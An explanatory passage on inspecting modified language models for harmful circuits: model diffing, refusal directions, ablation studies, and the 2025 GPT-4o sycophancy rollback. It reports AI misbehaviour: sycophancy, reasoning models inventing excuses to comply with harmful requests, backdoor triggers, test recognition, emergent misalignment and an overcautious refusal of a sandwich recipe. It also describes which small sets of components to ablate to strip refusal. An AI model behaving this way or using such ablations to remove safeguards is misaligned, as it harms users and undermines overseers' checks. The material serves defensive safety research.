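# Checking modified AI models for harmful circuits before deployment

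## What a circuit check on a modified model involves

A large language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that are learned in training. Developers keep changing these weights after testing a model. They fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller set of examples), edit single facts in it, or try to erase knowledge they consider dangerous. Any of these changes can weaken a safeguard or create a harmful behaviour that ordinary tests miss. A circuit check is an attempt to catch such problems by looking inside the modified model, usually comparing it with an earlier version, called the reference model. A check meant to inform the decision to release a model is called a screen. The tools for these checks come from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs.

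In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday staff had noticed the problem, and late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

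OpenAI had put the update through a full round of tests. Automated evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and experienced staff talked with the model at length. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, along with high-stakes subjects such as suicide. A small group of real users then tried the new version and seemed to like it. None of the pre-release evaluations tested for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, though they talked more about tone and style. OpenAI launched the update anyway because the test results were good, and later said this was the wrong decision.

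The update combined several changes (better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data), each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. One of them added a reward for thumbs-up ratings to the model's training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, so the fault may have come from the combination rather than from any single change.

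### Activations, features and circuits

One invented exchange can illustrate all the basic terms. A user writes that he has quit his job to sell hand-painted umbrellas and asks for an opinion. The model replies that the idea is genius.

As the model processes the message, each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, at each word position. To produce it, attention heads move information from one position to another, and MLP blocks transform the information at each position. Both kinds of component add their results to a running total, so a researcher can examine how much any one component contributed.

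A direction is a line in the space of activations along which some property varies. To find one for flattery, a researcher collects the model's activations on flattering replies and on candid replies and subtracts the averages:

v = average(h | flattering) − average(h | candid)

where h is the activation at a chosen layer. Projecting a new activation onto v then gives a rough reading of how flattering the model is about to be.

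A feature is an internal pattern that stands for a recognisable concept, here perhaps "this person wants approval". A single neuron rarely works as a feature, because it often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite each activation h as a sum of a few features, h ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + …, where most of the strengths a are zero for any given text. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), uses a stricter definition, in which the pattern must both predict the concept and causally affect its expression.

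A circuit is a set of connected components that together cause a particular behaviour. In the umbrella case, the circuit might run from an attention head that carries "quit his job" forward, through the approval feature and then a feature for lavish praise, to the word "genius".

Two interventions test such stories. Steering adds or subtracts a direction while the model runs: the researcher replaces h with h + αv, where α sets the strength, and watches whether the praise grows or fades. Ablation switches a component or direction off, typically by replacing its activation with zero or with an average value. The effect of a component S is then the difference between two runs,

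effect(S) = M(normal run) − M(run with S replaced)

where M is some score for the behaviour, such as the model's preference for "genius" over "risky".

### Why a feature is weaker evidence than a circuit

Suppose the approval feature is twice as active in the modified model as in the reference model. The modified model may be using it to flatter or to break bad news more gently, or it may hardly be using it at all. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for confessing past faults that is found in a fine-tuned model but not in the original. The fine-tuned model may not use this feature, and the original may still have the means to confess. A circuit is more informative because it specifies what activates the feature and what the feature then affects.

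A circuit can still be wrong, because many tracing methods rely on approximations and some trace a simplified stand-in for the model. Circuits found in either way therefore need a causal test. A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if ablating it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour when the researcher replaces everything outside it with activations from a different run. Few circuits are small and also both necessary and sufficient. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit usually explains 60–80% of the behaviour's variance, partly because models often have several redundant routes to the same output. A route may therefore be harmful even if ablating it alone changes nothing.

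One of the fuller examples in a fine-tuned model concerns a harmless habit. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, compared a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with a version that further training had taught to reason at length before answering. They trained small add-on networks to supply the difference between the two models' MLP blocks, so that at each layer

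MLP_reference(x) + T(x) ≈ MLP_modified(x)

where T is the add-on, with 8,192 features in each of 28 layers. They then drew attribution graphs, which map how strongly one feature drives another, and traced the production of hesitation words such as "wait" to about 5,600 features, 2.4% of the total. Removing those features from the add-ons cut the length of responses by more than half, with no loss of accuracy on three of four benchmarks. Suppressing them in the modified model itself also shortened its responses, at a slight cost in accuracy. That last test matters most, because the add-ons are only an approximation.

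The method misses changes in attention because the add-ons capture only changes in MLP blocks. Hu and colleagues tested how much this mattered by putting the reference model's MLP blocks into the reasoning model. Little of the reasoning survived, so the MLP changes were essential for this behaviour. Hesitation is also convenient to trace because it appears in a single word. Most circuit-tracing methods explain one token (roughly a word) at a time, but flattery or deception can take a paragraph. Barez and colleagues list behaviour that unfolds over many tokens as an open problem. This limitation is a large part of why published checks so often stop at features or directions.

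### The steps of a screen

The idea of screening a model by its changes, now called model diffing, comes from software. Before approving an update, programmers usually read a diff, a list of the lines that changed, instead of rereading the whole program. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher who led OpenAI's Clarity team, proposed doing the same with neural networks. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), a research note from Anthropic that Olah co-wrote, credits the Clarity team with first posing the problem in 2018 and reports that Olah presented it as a safety strategy at a workshop in Iceland in 2019.

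Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, published his reading of Olah's position in 2019 as *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. In that account, inspecting a model before deployment gives the developer a second chance to discard it and train another if it has learned something dangerous. Hubinger added that the model must not be actively deceiving the inspection tools. He discussed model diffing separately, as a way to follow a model's development during training. Later literature has largely merged model diffing with inspection before deployment.

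The hope is that modifying a model changes little about its mechanisms. Lindsey and colleagues cite several results in which fine-tuned models kept using the mechanisms of the model they came from. If that holds, the list of changes should be short enough to read. A screen goes roughly as follows, with the April update as an example.

1. Choose a reference model. For the April update the natural choice is the GPT-4o version that users had the week before. A comparison shows only changes, so any fault that the two versions share drops out of the result. A developer who worries about older faults can go back to the base model, from before any chat training, and accept a much longer list of differences.

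2. Choose prompts, and run both models on the same ones. A set made up of mathematics and code might never activate whatever produces flattery. People asking for advice about their jobs and marriages would be a better bet.

3. Measure the internal difference. With a known direction this is cheap: compare the average projection in the two models. To find changes that nobody has thought of, the usual course is to train a sparse autoencoder on the reference model and record which of its features become more or less active in the modified one. Other methods train the autoencoder on the differences between the activations, or on both models together (a crosscoder), or model the changed computation as Hu and colleagues did.

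4. Name what changed. Someone, often another language model, reads the passages that activate each feature and writes a description. These names deserve some suspicion. When Hu and colleagues tested whether such descriptions could pick out text that activates the feature, the scores were 0.82–0.84 on the strongest examples and 0.69–0.73 on examples drawn evenly from the feature's range, where guessing would give 0.50. The name fits the vivid cases best.

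5. Test by steering or ablation whether the change drives behaviour.

6. Decide whether to release the model, retrain it, test it further or hold it back.

The fifth step is the most useful for judging whether a finding matters, and it needs to include both suppressing and amplifying the feature. Anthropic's *A "diff" tool for AI* (2026) compares language models from different companies. In Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, the researchers found a feature for rhetoric in line with the Chinese Communist Party. Suppressing it made the model willing to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, and amplifying it produced strongly pro-government statements. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they found a feature for American exceptionalism. Amplifying it produced assertions of American superiority, but suppressing it had no notable effect. The Llama feature can therefore cause the behaviour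 when amplified, but there is no sign that the model otherwise depends on it, a difference from the Qwen feature that a screen using only amplification would miss.

The April update failed at the sixth step. Testers had raised doubts, but the people deciding on the launch gave more weight to the encouraging user data. A report that features for praise had become more active would have gone to the same people, who had the same data. OpenAI has since said it will let behavioural problems, such as those involving deception or personality, block a launch even when the evidence is qualitative and the metrics look good.

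The flattery was visible in the model's replies, so examining its internals may not have been necessary. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) uses a black-box method, which needs only a model's inputs and outputs. Like the interpretability work, it starts from the complaint that evaluations detect only what their designers set out to measure. Barez and colleagues describe one method of this kind, in which a language model reads many pairs of replies to the same prompts and proposes hypotheses about how the two models differ. It matched a method based on sparse autoencoders on many dimensions and found more abstract differences in behaviour. This approach might well have been enough to detect a fault as visible as sycophancy. White-box methods, which use the model's internals, have a stronger case when the two models' replies look alike on every prompt the tester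 thinks to try.

### Which mechanisms count as harmful

Seven kinds of mechanism recur in the research on modified models:

- weakened refusal, where the internal signal that leads a model to decline dangerous requests becomes fainter or stops having an effect;
- production of harmful content, such as working instructions for a weapon (a model that never refuses may still have nothing dangerous to offer, so this is a separate matter from refusal);
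- a misaligned persona, a malicious or contemptuous character that affects answers on subjects far from the training data;
- deception, where the model represents one thing as true and asserts another;
- sycophancy;
- backdoor triggers, cues in the prompt that switch on a hidden behaviour, as in a test model (one deliberately trained to have a known fault) that behaves normally when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and turns harmful when it gives 2024;
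- recognition of tests, which can lead a model to behave well only while somebody is evaluating it and so casts doubt on every other result.

None of these labels shows whether a given change does harm, which depends on how it affects the model's responses to realistic requests. Strengthening refusal, for example, can make a model reject harmless requests. When researchers in Anthropic's project amplified a copyright-refusal feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the model refused to share a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, treating it as copyrighted. A developer might weaken refusal on purpose to remove behaviour like that.

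How the mechanism arose also matters. A modification can create a mechanism that the reference model lacked, as when training plants a backdoor. It can amplify one that both models have, so that an existing feature fires more often or feeds into different outputs. It can also release one that earlier training had suppressed. Lindsey and colleagues point to evidence that fine-tuning sometimes masks a capability in a way that is easy to reverse, so a later modification made with no harmful intent might bring it back.

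A screen designed for circuits with one of these histories can miss circuits with another. A list of features that exist only in the modified model will leave out an amplified feature, because the reference model has it too. The list can also include false alarms. Barez and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may rotate the direction that represents a concept, and that current feature-learning methods cannot distinguish a rotated feature from a new one.

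Anthropic suggests it is "possible" that its tool, which looks for features exclusive to one model, would have flagged the sycophancy in the April GPT-4o update before release. If OpenAI's own diagnosis is right, though, the tendency was already in GPT-4o and the update removed a restraint on it. The evidence of it would then have been a change in the strength of features that both versions shared, and a search for exclusive features could have found nothing.

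### How much a flag is worth

Even a good screen produces mostly false alarms when harmful modifications are rare. The following numbers are invented. Of 1,000 modified models, 10 are harmful. A screen catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It therefore flags 9 harmful models and 49 or 50 harmless ones, about 58 in all, and only about 15% of its flags are correct:

P(harmful | flag) = (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.15

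One harmful model is a miss: it passes the screen and goes on to release.

Reducing false alarms helps far more here than improving detection. Even if the screen caught all 10 harmful models, only about 17% of its flags would be correct. But if a follow-up steering test cleared four out of every five harmless models on the list and none of the harmful ones, 9 of the roughly 19 models left would be harmful, or nearly half.

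The share of harmful models also matters when reading published detection rates. Researchers often score their methods on collections of test models, and half the models in such a collection can easily be harmful. With the same 90% detection rate and 5% false positive rate, about 95% of the flags in that collection would be correct. If a developer used the method to screen routine updates, of which one in a hundred was harmful, only about 15% of the flags would be correct.

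## Fine-tuning that weakens refusal of harmful requests

In the calculation above, one update in a hundred was harmful. For weakened refusal that share may be far too low, because a developer can cause the fault with harmless training data. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning a chat model on innocuous examples could make it refuse fewer dangerous requests. The usual explanation was forgetting, meaning that training on the new task had overwritten weights that refusal depended on.

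Newer evidence points to a cause other than forgetting. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) studied open models trained to reason step by step about mathematics, science or code. It compared their answers to 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark with those of the same models before reasoning training. The share of unsafe answers rose from less than 5% before the training to 60–95% after it. The pattern held across several model families, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and included s1.1-7B, which was trained on only 1,000 reasoning examples. A language model graded the answers from 1 (completely safe) to 5, with a threshold of 2 for unsafe, so the totals include mild cases, but that cannot account for a rise of this size.

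The unsafe answers often followed a chain of thought, the working a reasoning model produces before it answers, that included an innocent reason for the request. When one model was asked for a strategy to steal customers' card details from a shop, its chain of thought treated the user as a security professional testing the shop's defences, though the user had not suggested this. In other cases, the chain of thought treated the request as being for a story or for teaching. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, after jailbreaks, the prompts people write to get around a model's refusals. They searched the training data of s1.1 for the typical phrases ("maybe the user", "hypothetical") and found none. Such reasons accompanied only 20–60% of the unsafe answers, so much of the loss of refusal needs another explanation.

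This fault was visible in the replies, like the flattery in the April update. But testing with plain harmful requests does not reveal every loss of refusal. In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) fine-tuned three Qwen3.5 models on 1,000 sycophantic replies mixed with 1,000 ordinary instruction examples. This substantially weakened refusal when the harmful request ended with a passage urging the model to comply.

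Wang and colleagues also tried to limit the damage through a single sycophancy feature. They added the feature's direction to the activations during training, so that training would put less of the trait into the weights, and removed it before testing. In the largest model, this left 62% less sycophancy than ordinary fine-tuning, but refusal of plain harmful requests rose by only 2.1%, and random directions could match such gains. Refusal under pressure rose by 41.1% in the same model, which recovered about 95% of the loss. That result comes from a version they had selected, so it probably overstates the benefit. A low reading on a sycophancy feature is therefore poor evidence that a model still refuses harmful requests, and a screen's test prompts should include some in which the user pressures the model.

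### Measuring refusal with a direction

Most internal checks of refusal use a direction built like the flattery direction in the umbrella example, but from prompts that the reference model refuses and prompts that it answers:

r = average(h | refused) − average(h | answered)

This is the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues made it prominent in 2024 by showing that a single direction largely controlled refusal in the chat models they studied. The projection of a new activation h onto it is

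s(h) = (h · r) / ‖r‖

where h · r is the dot product (multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results) and ‖r‖ is the length of r. A high score means that the activation resembles those on refused prompts.

In an invented example, harmful prompts score 8 on average before fine-tuning and harmless prompts score 2. Afterwards, the averages are 5 and 2. The gap has halved from 6 to 3, which looks alarming.

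The effect on the model's replies depends on how its later layers use the score. Suppose the scores of harmful prompts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and fine-tuning lowers their mean from 8 to 5. If the model refuses any prompt scoring above 4, it refused practically all harmful prompts before fine-tuning and now answers about 16% of them. If the threshold is 6 instead, the share answered rises from about 2% to 84%. Fine-tuning may also have moved the threshold or rotated the direction itself. If the direction has rotated, the old direction r gives a low reading for a model that refuses as firmly as ever. The developer therefore still has to send the modified model harmful requests and read the replies.

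### Recognising harm and deciding to comply

A lower refusal score does not show whether the modified model has stopped recognising dangerous requests or still recognises them and answers anyway.

Yong and Bach tested whether the reasoning models still recognized harmful requests by giving them the same 313 prompts with an instruction to label each one safe or unsafe. The models labelled 95–99% of them unsafe. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the chain of thought included a statement that the request was harmful or illegal. The models had kept the relevant knowledge, so simple forgetting is unlikely to explain their weakened refusals.

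To see what had changed, Yong and Bach extracted two directions from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the reference model for s1.1-7B. For the compliance direction they used system prompts that pushed the model either to help or to refuse, on 100 safety-related questions such as how to kill a Python process (a harmless programming task). For the perceived-harmfulness direction, the system prompts pushed it to call the question safe or unsafe. In each case they subtracted the average activations of the two sets of responses. They then measured the modified model at each layer l with a slightly different projection,

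score at layer l = (hₗ · vₗ) / ‖V‖

where vₗ is the direction at that layer and V joins the directions of all layers into one long list. Dividing by a common length makes the layers comparable.

At the last token of a harmful request, before any reasoning, the reference model had a strongly negative compliance score and the modified model a strongly positive one. The scores then moved further during the chain of thought. Across 102 cases that Yong and Bach checked by hand, a self-jailbreaking sentence, in which the model makes an excuse for complying, raised compliance by 3.1 on average and lowered perceived harmfulness by 2.9. As a control, they regenerated each such sentence until it no longer contained an excuse. The replacements changed compliance by only −0.2 and perceived harmfulness by 0.1. When they steered perceived harmfulness back up immediately after the excuse, the model refused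 more often, and stronger steering produced more refusals.

So the reasoning training had made the model readier to comply but left its ability to recognise harm largely intact. The internal reading of harm fell only later, as the model wrote its excuses. It is less certain how much the excuses matter. Compliance was already high before the first excuse, and many unsafe answers had none, so the model may sometimes have complied even without them. But Yong and Bach cite work by Jiang and colleagues in which reasoning models became substantially safer when made to answer without thinking, so the excuses probably contribute to compliance. This evidence all concerns directions, mainly in one model, and nobody has traced the circuit that connects an excuse to the answer.

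Yong and Bach repaired s1.1-7B by retraining it on data that included as few as 50 examples of careful reasoning about safety, which raised refusal above 95%. About 37% of the repaired model's safe answers still followed an excuse in the chain of thought, so a screen that searched the reasoning for excuses would have raised false alarms. The compliance direction would have worked better as a screen, because the model's score on it fell along with the harmful behaviour.

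A small study of a different model supports the view that recognising harm is separate from refusing. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, examined Sarvam-30B, a model for English and the major Indian languages that often answers harmful requests in the Indian languages that it would refuse in English. They built one direction from harmful and harmless prompts and another from refused and answered ones. The two were almost perpendicular at every layer (their cosine never exceeded 0.10, where 1 would mean the same direction). The model represented harm in the middle layers, in much the same way in every language, and the change that accompanied refusal was largest near the output.

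Steering the model by adding the harm direction at every step of the reply made it refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had been answering, but only 4% of the harmless ones. Adding the refusal direction worked in at most one trial out of five, even though it cleanly separated refusals from answers. A direction can therefore indicate refusal well without being an effective way to control it, which complicates screening with the refusal direction. Kompella and Mahajan compared languages within one model, not versions before and after fine-tuning, so their result shows that the two steps can become disconnected but not that fine-tuning causes this.

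Besides studying directions, they estimated which components drive refusal. In the final layer, one block made refusal more likely, while the attention heads made it less likely. Halving the output of those heads restored refusal for 54% of the harmful requests the model had answered, with little loss of fluency. Editing only the individual heads that the tracing had identified had no effect.

### Searches for the circuit behind refusal

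Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, turned the search for a safety circuit into a training problem. Yu and colleagues presented the method at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. They attach a switch to each attention head and each MLP neuron, leave the model's weights alone, and train only the switches. In its basic form the training minimises

difference(full model, masked model) + λ × (number of units switched on)

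where the difference is between the two models' predictions on the chosen task and λ sets how strongly the search favours a small circuit. For refusal they train two sets of switches together. One should leave a small fragment that still refuses, and the other should leave the rest of the model, able to do everything except refuse. A penalty discourages overlap between them. The search needs only about 100 examples.

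In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ablating 3.03% of the attention heads and 0.79% of the neurons raised the rate of harmful answers from 0.8% to 96.9% on requests like those used in the search. On AgentHarm, a different benchmark, the rate rose from 7.9% to 81.5%. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.7% to 64.2%, so the ablation did some general damage, but far too little to explain the loss of refusal. These results are good evidence that refusal depends on the ablated components.

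Yu and colleagues also claim that the small fragment is sufficient. With only 0.32% of heads and 1.38% of neurons left on, the model gave no harmful answers. But a fragment that refused every request or produced nonsense would also give no harmful answers. They encountered this problem in a control experiment on backdoors, where they attributed a rate of 0% to the model's collapse.

The fragment also differs from the set of components whose removal broke refusal, with about a tenth as many heads and more neurons. When Yu and colleagues searched only among neurons, ablating 0.32% of them and no heads still raised the rate of harmful answers to 96.1%. Evidently, several small sets of components can serve as the refusal circuit. A developer who runs the search before and after fine-tuning could therefore get two different lists even if the mechanism has not changed.

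In one experiment, they fine-tuned a model to be more helpful, using a standard dataset with no harmful purpose. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the share of harmless responses to AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, from 95.0% to 89.3%. When they excluded the refusal circuit from the training, the share stayed at about 94.0%. This suggests that the fine-tuning weakened refusal mostly by altering the circuit, although the whole effect was small.

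SafeSeek has also found circuits in models that already had a harmful modification. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to refuse any request containing a particular nonsense phrase. Ablating 0.42% of its neurons reduced the trigger's success rate from 100% to zero on similar prompts and to 0.4% on a different dataset. A subtler backdoor, which made the model misclassify news written in a poetic style, still worked on 30.1% of inputs from a different dataset after ablation. In both cases the search used examples containing the trigger, which a developer screening an unfamiliar model would not have.

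The most economical of the methods looks for individual neurons. Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, who work for the security company Palo Alto Networks, start from the fact that a chat model usually shows in its first word whether it will refuse. Their measure, the refusal gap, is

F = average score of refusing openers − average score of complying openers

where the scores are the model's preferences for words such as "Sorry" and "Sure". They run the model on a harmful prompt and again on a copy with its key words misspelt, which disturbs recognition of those words. Each neuron n then gets an importance

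Iₙ = cₙ × Δaₙ

where cₙ is how strongly the neuron's output pushes F up or down, and Δaₙ is how much its activation changed between the two runs. A neuron ranks high only if it reacts to the change and can also influence the opening word.

Liu and colleagues selected the top 50 of Qwen3-4B's 350,208 neurons. All 50 were in the last fifth of the network. Ablating them reduced the refusal gap by 64% on the 16 prompts used to find them and by 56.6% on 200 new ones. Ablating 50 random neurons from the same layers changed it by 0.2%. They also copied the 50 neurons' activations from harmful prompts into runs on six harmless ones, and the model refused all six.

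The ablation more than halved the internal gap but hardly changed harmful compliance, a real example of the pattern in the invented scores above. On 520 AdvBench requests, it changed the form of 80% of the responses, but only three gave harmful help, all with disclaimers. In 57% of cases, the model replaced its stock refusal with a warning that the act was illegal or unethical. Liu and colleagues conclude that the 50 neurons control the wording of a refusal, while the underlying caution is spread more widely.

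A second test in the same work fits that conclusion less well. After the ablation, the model's replies to 12 of the 14 prompts it had refused counted as compliance. Liu and colleagues generated only 60 tokens per reply in this test, which may explain the difference, since a reply can start without refusing and then turn into a warning.

Liu and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5-7B before and after chat training. All the weight changes above their threshold were in the attention heads, and none were in the 50 refusal neurons, yet the refusal gap grew from about 4 to about 16. They infer that training did not change the neurons themselves but changed the input they received from attention. If so, a screen that inspected only the neurons' own weights would have missed this increase in refusal, and it could also miss a decrease.

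The results also depend heavily on the model family. The same kind of ablation reduced the gap by 61% in Qwen3-4B and by 39% in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, but did not reduce it in Gemma-2-9B. Unit 42, the company's research team, nevertheless recommends perturbation probing as a diagnostic before deployment. The company also sells security products for the weaknesses that the diagnostic would reveal. The published experiments show how much refusal depends on a few neurons in some models, but they do not measure how often the method would catch a harmful update.

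A group of neurons can also be harmful in one setting and useful in another. Liu and colleagues looked for the neurons behind sycophancy in Qwen3.5-2B. On 30 questions, ablating 20 neurons reduced the rate at which the model abandoned correct answers when challenged by a user from 36.7% to zero. But ablating 10 of the sycophancy neurons also reduced the rate at which the model corrected false statements in a user's question from 51.5% to zero on 200 prompts. The same neurons seem to make the model more likely to reject any claim, whether the user's or its own.

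### The weights that produce harmful answers

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, searched for the weights that let a model produce harmful content once it no longer refuses. They collected harmful answers from jailbroken versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two Qwen2.5 models. For each weight w they then estimated what would happen to those answers if the weight were zero:

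change in L ≈ −w × ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss, which is high when the model assigns an answer low probability, and ∂L/∂w is the slope of L with respect to the weight w. A weight with a large positive change helps to produce harmful text. Orgad and colleagues excluded weights that also mattered for ordinary instructions and set the remaining candidates to zero.

The resulting set contained 0.0005–0.001% of all weights, or roughly 40,000–80,000 in a model with eight billion. Removing them sharply reduced harmful answers under several kinds of jailbreak, including one that disabled refusal. With refusal disabled, the model often produced incoherent text instead of a usable harmful answer. Removing the next-ranked weights or random weights of similar size did not have the same effect. The model kept most of its general abilities, but it followed instructions less well and began to refuse some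 harmless questions about finance.

When Orgad and colleagues identified these weights from requests for malware alone, removing them also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. The sets of weights found from different harms overlapped substantially with each other, but hardly at all with the set for trivia questions. The altered models could still detect harmful requests, refuse them and explain the danger. A developer can therefore check separately how well a modified model recognises harm, refuses requests and produces harmful content. Two modified models that have lost the same amount of refusal may differ greatly in their ability to produce harmful content.

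Orgad and colleagues claim only that the weights are necessary. Keeping them and zeroing everything else destroys the model. The work does not trace how the weights act together, so it locates part of a mechanism but does not map a circuit. Fine-tuning on harmful examples largely reversed the change and brought the harmful answers back, though some only looked like instructions and had little useful content. A good result on one version of a model is therefore weak evidence about the next version.

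Training can change whether a model has a separate set of weights for producing harmful text. Orgad and colleagues studied OLMo-3-7B, whose developers have published versions from successive stages of training. After pretraining, and again after training on example conversations, removing the candidate weights reduced harmful output mainly by strengthening refusal, and the effect collapsed once the researchers disabled refusal. Starting with the next stage, which trained the model to prefer some answers over others, removing the weights impaired the production of harmful text beyond the effect on refusal. A developer who relied on results from before that stage would have been misled about the model after it.

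### Finding the old circuit in the modified model

Comparing circuits before and after fine-tuning requires a way to tell whether two circuits are the same. This may be feasible, since the fine-tuning results Lindsey and colleagues collected suggest that modified models mostly keep their old mechanisms. Orgad and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Lee and colleagues that preference training had taught a model to bypass rather than erase the toxic tendencies it acquired in pretraining, and that steering could bring them back. The directions that Yong and Bach took from a reference model also worked in the modified one.

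Lists of components are harder to match. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether circuits are consistent, meaning that the same parts recur from one example of a task to the next, and specific, meaning that removing a task's circuit harms that task more than removing another task's circuit does. They used five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions. None of the tasks concerned safety.

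For each of 1,000 examples per task they traced a separate circuit Cᵢ, made up of the top 10% of units. The circuit for the whole task, S, contained the units that appeared in at least half of these. Consistency is then the average share of an example's circuit that the task circuit covers:

reuse = average of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

Specificity was the fall in a task's accuracy after ablating its own circuit, minus the average fall after ablating the circuits of the other five tasks. All of this was done with two tracing methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which both estimate the effect of replacing a unit's activation without making every replacement.

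| Units in the circuit | Tracing method | Median reuse | Specificity gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Attention heads and whole MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Single MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Single MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks were easy to recognise across examples because the same parts appeared in nearly every task. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. If such a circuit reappears after fine-tuning, that may show only that the model still needs the components it uses for most tasks. Neuron circuits were specific to their tasks, but hardly any neurons recurred across examples. Preliminary tests with sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B gave similar results.

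The circuit found depended heavily on the tracing method. Li and Subramani measured the overlap of two circuits as the number of shared units divided by the number of distinct units in the two combined. For heads and MLP blocks, the two methods' circuits for the same task in the same model overlapped by 0.23 on average, while circuits that EAP-IG found for different tasks overlapped by 0.56. A developer who traced the reference model with one method and the modified model with the other could easily conclude that fine-tuning had rebuilt the mechanism even if it had not.

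These results do not rule out a stable refusal circuit. Liu and colleagues split their prompts into two random halves, identified 50 neurons from each, and found that 47 were the same. They rank neurons by their effect over many prompts, so the ranking can be stable even if individual prompts use different neurons. SafeSeek's circuits are also more specific than most in Li and Subramani's study, since removing them destroys refusal but leaves most other abilities intact, which is what SafeSeek's search selects for.

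Even so, a change in the list needs to be compared with a baseline. Repeating perturbation probing on the same model gives 47 of the same 50 neurons. But Liu and colleagues found an overlap of only about 30%, or 15 neurons, when they left the model unchanged and measured refusal by a different opening word. So if a developer finds only 15 of the same neurons after fine-tuning, the model may merely have learned to begin its refusals with another word.

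The developer can make a better comparison by ablating the reference model's refusal circuit in both models and measuring the effect on refusal of the same harmful requests, with a random set of components of equal size as a control. Suppose both models refuse 95% of harmful requests when intact, and the ablation reduces refusal by 60 percentage points in the reference model but by only 5 in the modified one. The modified model then probably refuses through a different mechanism. If the modified model refuses only 10% when intact, the developer can learn very little from the small drop, because there was little refusal to remove.

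## Narrow bad training data that makes a model broadly misaligned

Fine-tuning can also worsen a model's answers to questions unrelated to the fine-tuning data. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code containing a security flaw. When they asked the modified model open questions on unrelated subjects, some of its answers praised dictators, recommended crimes or argued for enslaving humans. They named the effect emergent misalignment.

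GPT-4o graded every answer for alignment and coherence, each from 0 to 100. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 on alignment and at least 50 on coherence, which excluded gibberish. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) points out that the rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight selected questions but only 6% on a set of 48 fixed in advance.

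As a control, Betley and colleagues trained a model on nearly the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. Since the code barely changed, the misalignment seems to come from what the examples imply about the assistant's intentions.

That contrast has not held up in every model. When Nadaf trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on each dataset, the educational version produced a higher share of misaligned answers (4.5–8.0%) than the ordinary insecure code (1.8–5.2%). In the first training step, though, the ordinary version pushed the model slightly harder towards misaligned answers, as expected.

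Many datasets besides insecure code can have this effect. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated wrong answers to 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Training GPT-4o on any set of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, while training it on the matching correct answers did not. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones, and they are harder to spot when checking training data by eye.

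### OpenAI's search for persona features

To find out what had changed inside these models, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from the middle layer of the base GPT-4o, before any chat training. They applied it to the chat version of GPT-4o, the reference model, and to the fine-tuned versions. They trained it on the base model because they expected the relevant concepts to form in pretraining. As a result, the autoencoder can show that fine-tuning amplified an existing feature, but it has no feature for a concept that fine-tuning created.

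They ran the models on 44 prompts designed to bring out misaligned answers, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. For each feature i they computed the change

Δᵢ = average(aᵢ in the modified model) − average(aᵢ in the reference model)

where aᵢ is the feature's strength, averaged over all the words except the system prompt. They ranked the features by their average rise across nine misaligned models and kept the top 1,000.

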